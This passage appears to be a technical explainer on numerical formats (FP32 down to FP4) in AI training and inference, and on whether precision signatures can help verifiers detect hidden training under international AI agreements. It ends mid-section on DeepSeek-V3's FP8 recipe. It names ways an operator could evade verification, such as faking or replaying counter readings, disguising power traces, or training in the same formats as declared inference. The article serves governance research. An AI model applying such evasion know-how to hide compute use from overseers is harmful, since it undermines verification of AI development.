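# Numerical precision as a sign of AI training, and how FP8 and FP4 training weaken it

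## How numbers are stored in training and in inference

Numerical precision is how finely a number format can distinguish nearby values, and it depends mainly on the number of bits in the format. A neural network is largely made up of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The language model Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion of them. *Training* adjusts the weights, while *inference* runs the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to produce outputs. Training has conventionally needed more precise numbers than inference, so an inspector checking an agreement on AI development might hope to recognise training by a *precision signature*, a pattern in the number formats in use on a chip. Whether a usable signature exists depends on the arithmetic of rounding.

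### Sign, exponent and mantissa

AI chips mostly work with floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Where a chemist writes 6.02 × 10²³, with some digits and a power of ten, a floating-point number has a sign bit, a *mantissa* (the digits, which some authors call the fraction) and an *exponent* (the power of two). Its value is

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{M}}\right) \times 2^{\,e-B}$$

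Here $s$ is the sign bit, $m$ and $e$ are the whole numbers in the $M$ mantissa bits and the exponent bits respectively, and $B$ is a fixed offset that allows negative powers. For example, 5 = 1.25 × 2², so in a format with seven mantissa bits and an offset of 127, the mantissa field holds 32 (because 32/128 = 0.25) and the exponent field holds 129.

Exponent bits set a format's range, meaning how large or small a number it can store. Mantissa bits set its precision. With $M$ mantissa bits, a format has $2^{M}$ evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider between larger numbers. For example, a format with seven mantissa bits has 128 values from 1 up to 2, about 0.0078 apart, and another 128 from 1,024 up to 2,048, which are 8 apart.

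Rounding moves a value that falls between two representable numbers to one of them, normally the nearest. Outside the format's range, a number that is too large overflows to infinity or *saturates* at the largest value available, and a number that is too small *underflows* to zero. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, point out that saturation only clips the size of an extreme value, whereas underflow can remove a small one entirely.

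These are the floating-point formats that matter most. The names of the smaller ones give the number of exponent and mantissa bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a sign bit.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest normal value | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
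| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.0156 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

("Normal" is there because most formats also have a few evenly spaced values between the smallest normal one and zero. In FP16 these *subnormal* values reach down to 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.)

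FP32, or single precision, was the ordinary training format until the late 2010s. FP16 and BF16 each take half the storage. FP16 keeps a fairly long mantissa but has less range than FP32. BF16, which Google introduced, keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits but has a shorter mantissa, so a BF16 number is in effect an FP32 number without its last sixteen bits. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues emulated BF16 on ordinary hardware in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) by rounding FP32 numbers and setting those sixteen bits to zero. BF16 is eight times coarser than FP16, but it became the de facto standard for training large models because its wide range made training more stable and simpler, according to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

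Eight bits are too few for one format to serve every purpose. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, therefore describes two. It recommends E4M3 for weights and for *activations*, the intermediate values that pass from one layer of a network to the next. It recommends E5M2, which has a wider range, for *gradients*, the values the training program uses to adjust each weight. E4M3 breaks with convention by having no infinities, and the bit patterns this frees raise its maximum from 240 to 448.

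The four-bit format E2M1 has two exponent bits, which allow four settings, and one mantissa bit, which allows two values at each setting: 0 and 0.5, 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 6. E2M1 can represent only these eight magnitudes, each with a plus or minus sign, so it cannot represent 5, for example.

INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced. It stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scale factor to recover the real values. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice between the two eight-bit approaches depends mainly on outliers, the few values much larger than the rest. INT8 was the most accurate for evenly spread values. For bell-shaped distributions it came a close second to a floating-point format with only two exponent bits, and a format with four exponent bits won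 only when the outliers were severe. INT8 hardware is also cheaper to build because it needs fewer logic gates. By the paper's count, a multiply-and-add unit for FP8 with four exponent bits needs 53% more gates than an INT8 unit if it sums into 16 bits, and 183% more if it sums into 32. The researchers work at Qualcomm, which has an interest in efficient inference on small devices, where INT8 was already common.

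### Scale factors and blocks

The numbers in a network rarely fit the range of an eight-bit or four-bit format, so software scales them first. It finds the largest magnitude in a *tensor* (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), picks a scale factor that puts this magnitude near the top of the format's range, and rounds the scaled numbers to values the format can represent. Engineers call this conversion to fewer bits *quantization*. After the multiplication, the software reverses the scaling. One scale factor per tensor is often enough for FP8 but usually not for four-bit formats, because a single outlier would set the scale for millions of ordinary values and cause many of them to round to zero.

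*Block scaling* gives each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, tested a family of such formats that several chip and software companies had standardised. In MXFP4, the four-bit format in the family, 32 E2M1 values share one eight-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. Its block scale is an E4M3 number, which can fall between powers of two, and a further FP32 scale covers the whole tensor. The block scales add slightly to the storage per value, which *MXCode* (2026), a paper on compressing models for these formats, gives as the element bits plus the scale bits divided by the block size. That comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 for NVFP4.

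For concreteness, take a block of four numbers (a real one would have 32): 0.70, −0.33, 0.05 and 0.02. The conversion procedure that Rouhani and colleagues used sets the scale to

$$X = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 (\max_i |V_i|) \rfloor - 2}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and the 2 is there because the largest power of two in E2M1 is 4 = 2². The largest magnitude, 0.70, lies between 2⁻¹ and 2⁰, so the logarithm rounds down to −1 and the scale is 2⁻³ = 0.125. Each number then goes through a division, a rounding to the nearest E2M1 value, and a multiplication back.

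| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest E2M1 value | Restored, MXFP4 | Restored, NVFP4-style scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.60 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.703 |
| −0.33 | −2.64 | −3 | −0.375 | −0.352 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.059 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column repeats the calculation with a scale of 0.1172, the E4M3 number closest to 0.70/6, and leaves out the tensor-wide scale. The finer scale maps the largest number almost exactly to 6, but the smallest number is still lost. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists as one of the format's advantages that the largest value in each block of sixteen is stored at close to FP8 precision.

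If an outlier of 7 replaces 0.70, the MXFP4 scale becomes 1. The outlier saturates at 6, −0.33 rounds to −0.5, and both small numbers round to 0. An outlier reduces precision only within its own block, so keeping blocks small limits how many values it affects.

### One training step

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of matrix multiplications. Let $X$ be the inputs to one layer, with a row for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and let $W$ be the layer's weights. In the *forward pass* the layer computes

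$$Y = XW$$

and hands $Y$ to the next layer, and so on until the model produces a prediction. A *loss* function then measures how wrong the prediction was.

The *backward pass* goes through the layers in reverse and works out how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. Each layer receives $G$, the gradient for its outputs, and performs two multiplications:

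$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = G\,W^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top} G$$

The left-hand multiplication gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which becomes $G$ for the layer below, and the right-hand one gives the gradient for the weights. NVIDIA's engineers call the three multiplications Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. All three take about the same amount of arithmetic, so a common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass.

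The *optimizer*, the part of the program that changes the weights, runs last. In its simplest form it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, \partial L/\partial w$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. These averages are called the *optimizer state*.

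A network with a single weight shows the cycle. Suppose the weight is 1, the input is 2, the desired output is 2.5, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is 0.5 too low, so the gradient for the output is −0.5. The gradient for the input is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the gradient for the weight is −0.5 × 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the optimizer moves the weight from 1 to 1.001. A real training run makes many thousands of such corrections to billions of weights, and the small size of these corrections causes much of the trouble with low precision.

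This cycle uses low-bit formats for the inputs to the matrix multiplications. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (Perez, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the steps in code. Before each multiplication, the program scales the operands and converts them to FP8. The result is in a 16-bit format, and the program then undoes the scaling. In training, each layer needs three scale factors, one each for its weights, its incoming activations and the gradients passed back from the next layer. The optimizer works in FP16 or wider throughout, and the program must convert the weights to FP8 again after every update.

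Block scaling complicates the backward pass, which uses $W$ and $X$ with rows and columns exchanged. A block that runs along a row contains different numbers from one that runs down a column, so Rouhani and colleagues had to make two quantized versions of the same weights, one for each direction.

### Inference

Inference uses only the forward pass. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of energy use, describes two phases of inference in a language model. During *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills a *key-value cache* with intermediate results used to generate later tokens. During *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step.

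In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic units is the limit. In decode, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory because, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it uses the weights it loads for one generated token only once before the next step. Serving many users together lets the chip use each loaded weight for all of them, but each user still has a separate cache, and reading the caches remains slow however many users there are.

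Prefill is therefore close to the forward third of a training step, with big matrix multiplications over many tokens. Inference lacks the rest of the step, which consists of the loss, $G$, the backward multiplications and the optimizer. In the inference code of Perez and colleagues, each layer needs two scale factors instead of the three needed in training, and the program computes the one for the weights only once, when it loads the model. Hu and colleagues likewise point out that with four-bit formats, an operator running inference can quantize fixed weights and take time to calibrate the scales, whereas a training program has to keep requantizing weights, activations and gradients as they change.

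### The three devices of mixed-precision training

Replacing every FP32 number in a training program with a 16-bit one tends to harm training. *Mixed Precision Training* (Micikevicius, Narang, Diamos et al., 2017), a paper from Baidu and NVIDIA, is the classic account of why this happens and how to prevent it. Its method runs the forward and backward passes in FP16 and adds safeguards at three points where 16 bits are not enough.

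**Master weights.** In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078. If an update should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, ordinary rounding returns it to 1, the closer value. A thousand such updates should bring the weight to 2, but it stays at 1.

Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* that, in general, an update disappears if it is smaller than half the gap between the weight and the next value the format can represent. The problem gets worse late in training, when gradients shrink and the learning rate usually does too. They also proved, for a simplified class of models, that lowering the learning rate makes the weights stall further from their best values, whereas it normally lets them get closer.

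The remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, called the *master weights*, and have the optimizer update only that copy. Just above 1, FP32 values are about 0.0000001 apart, so an update of 0.001 is not lost to rounding. Before each forward pass, the program rounds the master weights to make a new 16-bit set. In the example, the BF16 weight stays at 1 for three steps. On the fourth, the master weight reaches 1.004, just over halfway to the next BF16 value, so the BF16 weight rounds up to 1.0078.

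FP32 master weights matter more for some models than for others. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech-recognition model with them, it matched full FP32 training, but applying updates directly to FP16 weights reduced its accuracy by 80% in relative terms. They found two causes. About 5% of the weight gradients were too small for FP16 even before the learning rate made them smaller. In addition, an update that FP16 can represent may still be lost to rounding when added to a weight about 2,048 times larger. (In BF16, which has three fewer mantissa bits, a factor of 256 can be enough.) When Zamirai and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with 16-bit storage throughout, its validation accuracy ended 7% below that of the FP32 run.

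But Narang and colleagues also wrote that training does not always need FP32 master weights. Nine years later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly said that they matter most for long runs and small learning rates, and that short fine-tuning runs with a large learning rate often work in BF16 alone.

In a model with 70 billion weights, the BF16 weights take up 140 gigabytes, the FP32 master weights add 280, and Adam's two running averages, also in FP32, add another 560. Inference doesn't need the extra 840 gigabytes, and developers have good reason to look for ways to store that data in fewer bits.

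**Loss scaling** keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero in FP16. The smallest positive value FP16 can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. If the program multiplies the loss by 1,024 before the backward pass, every gradient is also 1,024 times larger, because gradients are proportional to the loss. The gradient in this example becomes 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold with an error of about 0.1%. The program then converts the gradient to FP32, divides it by 1,024, and passes it to the optimizer.

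Narang and colleagues found that an object-detection network called Multibox SSD failed to train at all in FP16 without this scaling step. With a scaling factor of only 8, it trained to a score of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Their image classifiers trained successfully without scaling. The factor must not be so large that gradients overflow, and modern software adjusts it automatically. If an overflow occurs, the program skips that update and lowers the factor. After a long enough stretch without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

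BF16 has the range of FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling. Loss scaling is therefore a sign of FP16, and only indirectly of training, but it is still used. Qi and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers. Typically, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. The coarse rounding of BF16 caused the two programs to assign different probabilities to the same answer, which made training unstable. Going back to FP16, for which the standard software still supplies loss scaling, largely fixed the problem. Perez and colleagues also needed loss scaling for FP8 training when the results of the multiplications were in FP16.

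**Wide accumulation.** Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many small products, often thousands. Adding them up is called *accumulation*, and it has its own version of the lost update. If a chip keeps adding 1 to a running total in BF16, the total stops growing at 256. The gap between neighbouring values becomes 2 there, so 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256. The same thing happens at 2,048 in FP16 and at 16,777,216 in FP32.

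Wang, Choi and colleagues call this effect swamping in *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018). When they added random numbers averaging 1 in their own 16-bit format, which had nine mantissa bits, the total stopped growing at around 4,096 terms. Splitting the sum into chunks of 32 or more and adding the subtotals largely avoided the problem. The more common solution, which Narang and colleagues adopted, is to multiply in the narrow format and add in FP32. Zamirai and colleagues note that the wide adder uses little chip area or energy compared with the multiplier, so nearly all AI chips have one.

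Both training and inference use wide accumulation, because the forward pass contains the same long sums in each. For example, the INT8 inference design that van Baalen and colleagues analysed adds its products in 27 bits. Only training needs master weights, which keep small updates from being lost to rounding, because inference doesn't update the weights.

### Stochastic rounding

There is a way to keep small updates without a wider format, which is to round at random. *Stochastic rounding* sends a number $x$ to one of its two neighbours, with a probability that depends on how close it is:

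$$P(\text{round up}) = \frac{x - x_{\text{below}}}{x_{\text{above}} - x_{\text{below}}}$$

The weight that should move from 1 to 1.001 in BF16 moves up one step, to 1.0078, with probability 0.001/0.0078125 = 0.128, and otherwise stays at 1. Neither result is exact, but the average is exactly 1.001. Over a thousand updates, the weight makes about 128 upward moves of 0.0078 each and ends close to 2, typically within about 0.1, whereas ordinary rounding left it at 1.

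Stochastic rounding is an old idea in numerical computing, and *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015) applied it to neural networks well before the current formats existed. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the recent work. The main theoretical advantage is that random errors partly cancel. In a sum of $n$ terms, the worst-case error grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ with high probability, while ordinary rounding allows it to grow as $n$.

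Stochastic rounding adds noise, because a random choice will often pick the farther of the two neighbouring values. Training programs therefore tend to use it selectively. According to the survey, it helps with gradients and weight updates, where a small persistent bias does harm, while ordinary rounding works better in the forward pass. Recent NVIDIA and AMD chips have instructions for stochastic rounding, but these use a limited number of random bits, so the probabilities are only approximate. Four-bit training recipes rely on stochastic rounding for gradients, and it is also one way to train without FP32 master weights.

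### Why frozen weights tolerate fewer bits

A finished model's weights no longer receive small updates, so each weight only has to be rounded close to its right value once. Rounding 1.001 to 1 changes a weight by 0.1%, and the error isn't repeated at later steps. In a long sum, some weights are rounded up and others down, so their errors partly cancel. The developer can also test the quantized model before releasing it and, if the damage is too great, correct the scales or leave a sensitive layer unquantized.

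Storing a trained model's weights in fewer bits for inference is well established. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) compressed the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits each in about four hours on one graphics processor, with negligible loss of accuracy. As it rounds weights, their method uses sample data to adjust those not yet rounded. Rounding to eight bits does not require this adjustment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an FP8 version of a new model that its developers made from BF16 weights by rounding to nearest, without further training or sample data.

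*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of how much accuracy models lose when they are run at lower precision. It covers more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. On one standard group of benchmarks, the eight-bit versions kept 99.75% of the BF16 score on average, and the versions with four-bit integer weights kept 99.36%. On a harder group, the smallest model kept only 96.1% with four-bit weights.

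Operators accept a small loss of accuracy because generating tokens mostly involves reading weights from memory. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B. In BF16, its weights take up 140 gigabytes and need at least two 80-gigabyte processors. In four bits, they take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one, which also eliminates traffic between processors.

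Activations are harder to store in few bits than weights. They change with every input, and Kurtić and colleagues cite outliers up to a hundred times the average. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), three models with both weights and activations in four bits kept between 86% and 97% of their BF16 accuracy, depending on the model and the method. Many operators don't reduce both to four bits. The four-bit models of Kurtić and colleagues kept their activations in sixteen bits, so the chip fetches four-bit weights from memory, expands them, and multiplies in sixteen-bit arithmetic.

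## The argument that precision gives training away

A state that limits its AI development puts itself at a disadvantage if a rival secretly carries on. States may therefore refuse limits unless they can check on each other, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Such a check involves an *operator*, who runs the chips, and a *verifier*, who wants to know what the operator is using them for.

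The verifier often needs to tell training from inference because many proposed rules cover only training. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect new capabilities and their risks to appear first in models that take a very large amount of computation to train. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposed international agreement that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. The EU AI Act already adds duties for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order that lasted until January 2025 required reports above 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both rules relied on developers' own figures.

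The same chips can run training or inference, so knowing where they are doesn't show which they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a verifier who knows about a data centre and wants to be sure that no large training run is going on inside it. One of their answers is *compute accounting*, in which the verifier confirms as many chip-hours of permitted work as possible, then checks that the remaining hours are too few for a prohibited run. This requires some way to sort chip-hours by kind of work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as a research question whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI work.

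(The line between training and inference is not perfectly clean. Reinforcement learning involves generating a great many answers, which is inference, and Scher and Thiergart allow that future agreements may have to cover inference too.)

### The four premises

Number formats look like a promising way to sort chip-hours because only training has small updates to protect from rounding. Getting from there to a usable test takes four premises:

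1. Training needs high-precision arithmetic.
2. Inference does not use it.
3. A verifier can observe the difference.
4. Hiding the difference would cost the operator a lot.

If all four premises hold, a verifier who sees a chip doing a lot of high-precision arithmetic can conclude that it is training, and a verifier who sees none can rule training out. Concluding that a chip is training depends on the second premise, so an operator who serves a model in BF16 would cause a false alarm even if every training run used FP32. Ruling training out depends on the first premise, so an operator who trains in FP8 could go undetected even if nobody served models in more than four bits.

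"High precision" is also vague unless one specifies which numbers it refers to. Wide accumulation can't distinguish training from inference, because both use it. Matrix multiplications account for most of a chip's arithmetic, so the format of their inputs should be the easiest to notice, but developers also gain the most from using fewer bits there. FP32 master weights are much more specific to training, but updating them takes only a small part of each training step.

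### Four tests for a signature

The premises apply four tests that can be used on any proposed sign of training. A sign is *necessary* if every training run must have it, and *exclusive* if only training produces it. It is *observable* if the verifier can measure it with the access available, and *costly to fake* if an operator would lose a lot by suppressing or imitating it.

Other proposed signs of training also do well on some tests and badly on others. Training has to change the weights in a chip's memory, and Heim and colleagues think an operator would find this difficult to avoid without slowing the run. But in 2024 they knew of no way for a cloud provider to watch for those changes, so this sign fails on observability. Power draw is easy to measure from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations of a data centre in which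 a detector could identify training by a power cycle that repeats about once a second. Other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector, so this sign is not fully exclusive.

Kimpson and colleagues argue that some way of hiding training will usually exist, so what matters is whether an operator can do it cheaply. With the only strategy that evaded their detector, an operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. A smaller increase may not deter a state. Scher and Thiergart estimate that faking a different sign might raise costs by 20%, which they think a state could afford.

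A sign of training is also more reliable if the gap between training and inference is very large to begin with. Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic in and out of a group of 128 chips working on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. The group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second in training, but only about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second in inference, roughly 1.5 million times less. Even if newer training methods cut the gradient traffic 10,000-fold, training would still need about 150 times as much traffic as inference. By comparison, 16-bit and 8-bit numbers differ by a factor of two, which an operator can close with a fairly small change.

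### What the literature claims for precision

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. In an appendix, they list what a cloud company could observe about a customer's work, including *performance counters* by numerical precision, which are running totals of a chip's operations in each format. They write that because low precision is common in AI, the counters can separate AI from most scientific computing and possibly from gaming. They add that the totals directly measure how much computation a customer has used.

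They suggest using other measurements in the same list to tell training from inference, such as power draw over time and the utilization of the chip's cores, which tends to be constant in training and variable in inference. They don't suggest this use for precision. They also expect disguising precision to cause a "moderate" loss of efficiency, compared with a "substantial" loss for disguising power draw, network traffic or utilization.

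Heim and colleagues ask first whether a workload is AI at all, and then which stage of a model's life it belongs to. Low-bit arithmetic is still good evidence that a workload is AI. A climate simulation typically runs in 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and has little use for four-bit matrix multiplication. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Counting operations by number format could help. The spread of FP8 and FP4 training should strengthen this evidence, because it makes the precision used in training less like that of scientific computing, but it also brings training closer to inference.

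Scher and Thiergart rate numerical precision "Low" as a way to separate training from inference, even though they expect the engineering to take less than a year. They write that training is "sometimes thought" to require higher precision, but they doubt that the difference is reliable enough for checking an international agreement. Their only evidence is that Inflection AI trained a large language model in FP8 in 2023.

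One case would be weak evidence about how most developers train, but Scher and Thiergart have in mind a state trying to evade detection, which needs only one method that works. They were also writing in November 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek described the FP8 training of its model DeepSeek-V3. "FP8 training" usually means that only the inputs to the matrix multiplications are in FP8, while the optimizer keeps a wider format, so the Inflection case doesn't show that training can do without high precision altogether.

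The two reports also differ in whom they expect to cheat. A cloud company owns the machines and can read the counters, although Heim and colleagues say this becomes difficult when a customer rents a bare machine without the company's software on it. A state that runs its own data centre controls everything. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that the operator controls the software that reads the on-chip measurements, and so could make up values or replay old ones. Ansari likewise considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging.

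The premise about cost has weakened most. Heim and colleagues mention unusual number formats as one way a customer might hide training, and they reason that a run loses more efficiency the more it is disguised. With a single run costing tens of millions of dollars, they thought these losses might deter many customers. That reasoning works for disguises that slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, tested four ways of disguising a run's electrical trace and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. But developers adopt FP8 because it makes training faster and cheaper, so an operator who drops 16-bit matrix multiplications may save money, and may not be trying to hide anything.

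More recent work on detection mostly relies on signs other than precision. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, but not number format. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer's update stood out most in the current a chip draws. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady peak utilization and characteristic communication patterns as signs of frontier-scale training. These signs may not last either. Heim and colleagues expect that providers will have to update their methods as algorithms and hardware change, and Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when an operator spreads training across several providers.

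### What a weakened cue is worth

A cue can lose most of its value without becoming completely uninformative. To see how, suppose that 5% of a data centre's chip-hours are training, and that a verifier picks an hour at random and checks it for high-precision arithmetic. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) Bayes' rule gives the effect of the cue on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{training} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{training})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{training})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{other})}$$

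The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the cue is in training than in other work. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the cue is 19 times more likely in training, the odds become 19 to 19, a probability of 50%. If it is 1.2 times more likely, the odds become 1.2 to 19, a probability of about 6%, so the verifier has learned almost nothing.

The table gives one way to get from the first case to the second.

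| Situation | Training hours with the cue | Other hours with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Chance of training if the cue is present | Chance of training if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises roughly hold | 95% | 5% | 19 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Much training drops high precision | 60% | 5% | 12 | 39% | 2.2% |
| Much inference uses high precision | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Both changes happen | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 6% | 4.0% |

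Low-precision training mainly makes the absence of the cue weaker evidence that no training is happening. In the second row, an alarm is still useful evidence of training, but an hour without the cue is about eight times more likely to be training than in the first row. High-precision inference mainly makes alarms less reliable, because most flagged hours are then not training. The precision at which operators serve their models therefore matters as much to a verifier as FP8 and FP4 training.

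Even in the first row, where the cue misclassifies only 5% of training hours and 5% of other hours, half of the hours it flags are not training, because other hours far outnumber training hours. Heim and colleagues make a similar point about workload classifiers in general, and suggest that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false positive leads to a report to a regulator.

A weak cue can still be useful when combined with others. Likelihood ratios multiply when the cues are independent, so about sixteen such cues with a ratio of 1.2 each would provide as much evidence as a single cue with a ratio of 19. Sixteen checks of the precision during the same run would not be independent, because an operator normally chooses the formats once and keeps to them. The extra evidence has to come from something else, such as power draw or network traffic.

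### Precision as a check on declared work

Scher and Thiergart reject precision as a way to recognise training, but they include it in another method that they rate "High". An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code and watches the data centre run its usual permitted work, such as inference with its most popular models, while recording power draw, network activity, numerical precision and similar measurements. The inspector then no longer needs the code and only checks whether later measurements match these. If they deviate significantly, the inspector asks to see the code again.

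This method doesn't require training to use any particular format. If an operator has shown the inspector a model that runs in FP8, and its chips later do a lot of BF16 arithmetic, the inspector has a reason to ask why. But hidden training in the same formats as the declared inference would pass this part of the check, so the other measurements would have to catch it. Scher and Thiergart also don't know how stable the recorded patterns would be over time, and the operator has to let inspectors back in after every major change. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this kind of matching on a single chip with good results, but measured only the current the chip drew.

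Precision can also help a verifier estimate how much hidden computation is possible. A chip uses less energy per operation in a narrow format than in a wide one, so a verifier must know the formats to convert a data centre's measured electricity use into a number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how tightly such a verifier can limit the hidden work. Once the verifier has checked the precision of the declared work, rerunning that work barely tightens the limit. The limit also depends on the format of the hidden work. The paper's minimum energy for a hidden operation is 0.51 picojoules in INT8 and 0.76 in FP16, so the same unexplained energy could power about 50% more operations if the operator can do the hidden work in INT8.

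## FP8 training at frontier scale

Eight-bit training is the most direct test of the first premise, that training needs high-precision arithmetic. If developers can use FP8 inputs for all three matrix multiplications in a training step and still get a model as good as one trained in BF16, then most of the arithmetic in training needs no more precision than inference does.

Researchers worked on FP8 training for years before it reached the largest models. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Huawei white paper, traces the idea to IBM, where researchers created E5M2 in 2018 by cutting the last eight bits off FP16. Accuracy fell sharply on some networks, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. IBM's 2019 version used E4M3 for weights and activations and kept E5M2 for gradients, and NVIDIA built this pair of formats into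 its H100 chip in 2022. That same year, Micikevicius and colleagues reported FP8 training of language models with up to 175 billion weights.

In *Inflection-2* (2023), the start-up Inflection AI reported training the model of that name, which Scher and Thiergart cite, on 5,000 H100s in FP8 mixed precision. The run took about 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), however, argues that the early FP8 methods were not stable enough to save developers money, and cites the trouble DeepSeek later went to as confirmation.

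### The DeepSeek-V3 recipe

DeepSeek-V3 is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the FP8 recipe in enough detail for other developers to copy it.

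Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad all take FP8 inputs. *scratch*, an annotated diagram of the model's backward pass, shows that Fprop outputs activations and Dgrad outputs the gradients for a layer's inputs, both in BF16, while Wgrad outputs the gradients for the layer's weights in FP32. Because Wgrad reads activations in FP8, the program can also store them in FP8 between the forward and backward passes, which takes half the memory of BF16.

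Each scale factor for activations covers a 1 × 128 tile, meaning 128 neighbouring values from the same token. A token has 7,168 values between layers, so it gets 56 scale factors. Weights have fewer outliers, and each of their scale factors covers a 128 × 128 block. As with other block-scaled formats, the backward pass needs a different grouping, so the program regroups the stored activations into 128 × 1 tiles before Wgrad.

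Gradients were the most sensitive to grouping. When DeepSeek used 128 × 128 blocks for the activation gradients of a 16-billion-weight model, training diverged: the loss rose instead of falling. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ greatly in size between tokens, so in a block that spans 128 tokens, a few large ones set the scale for the rest.

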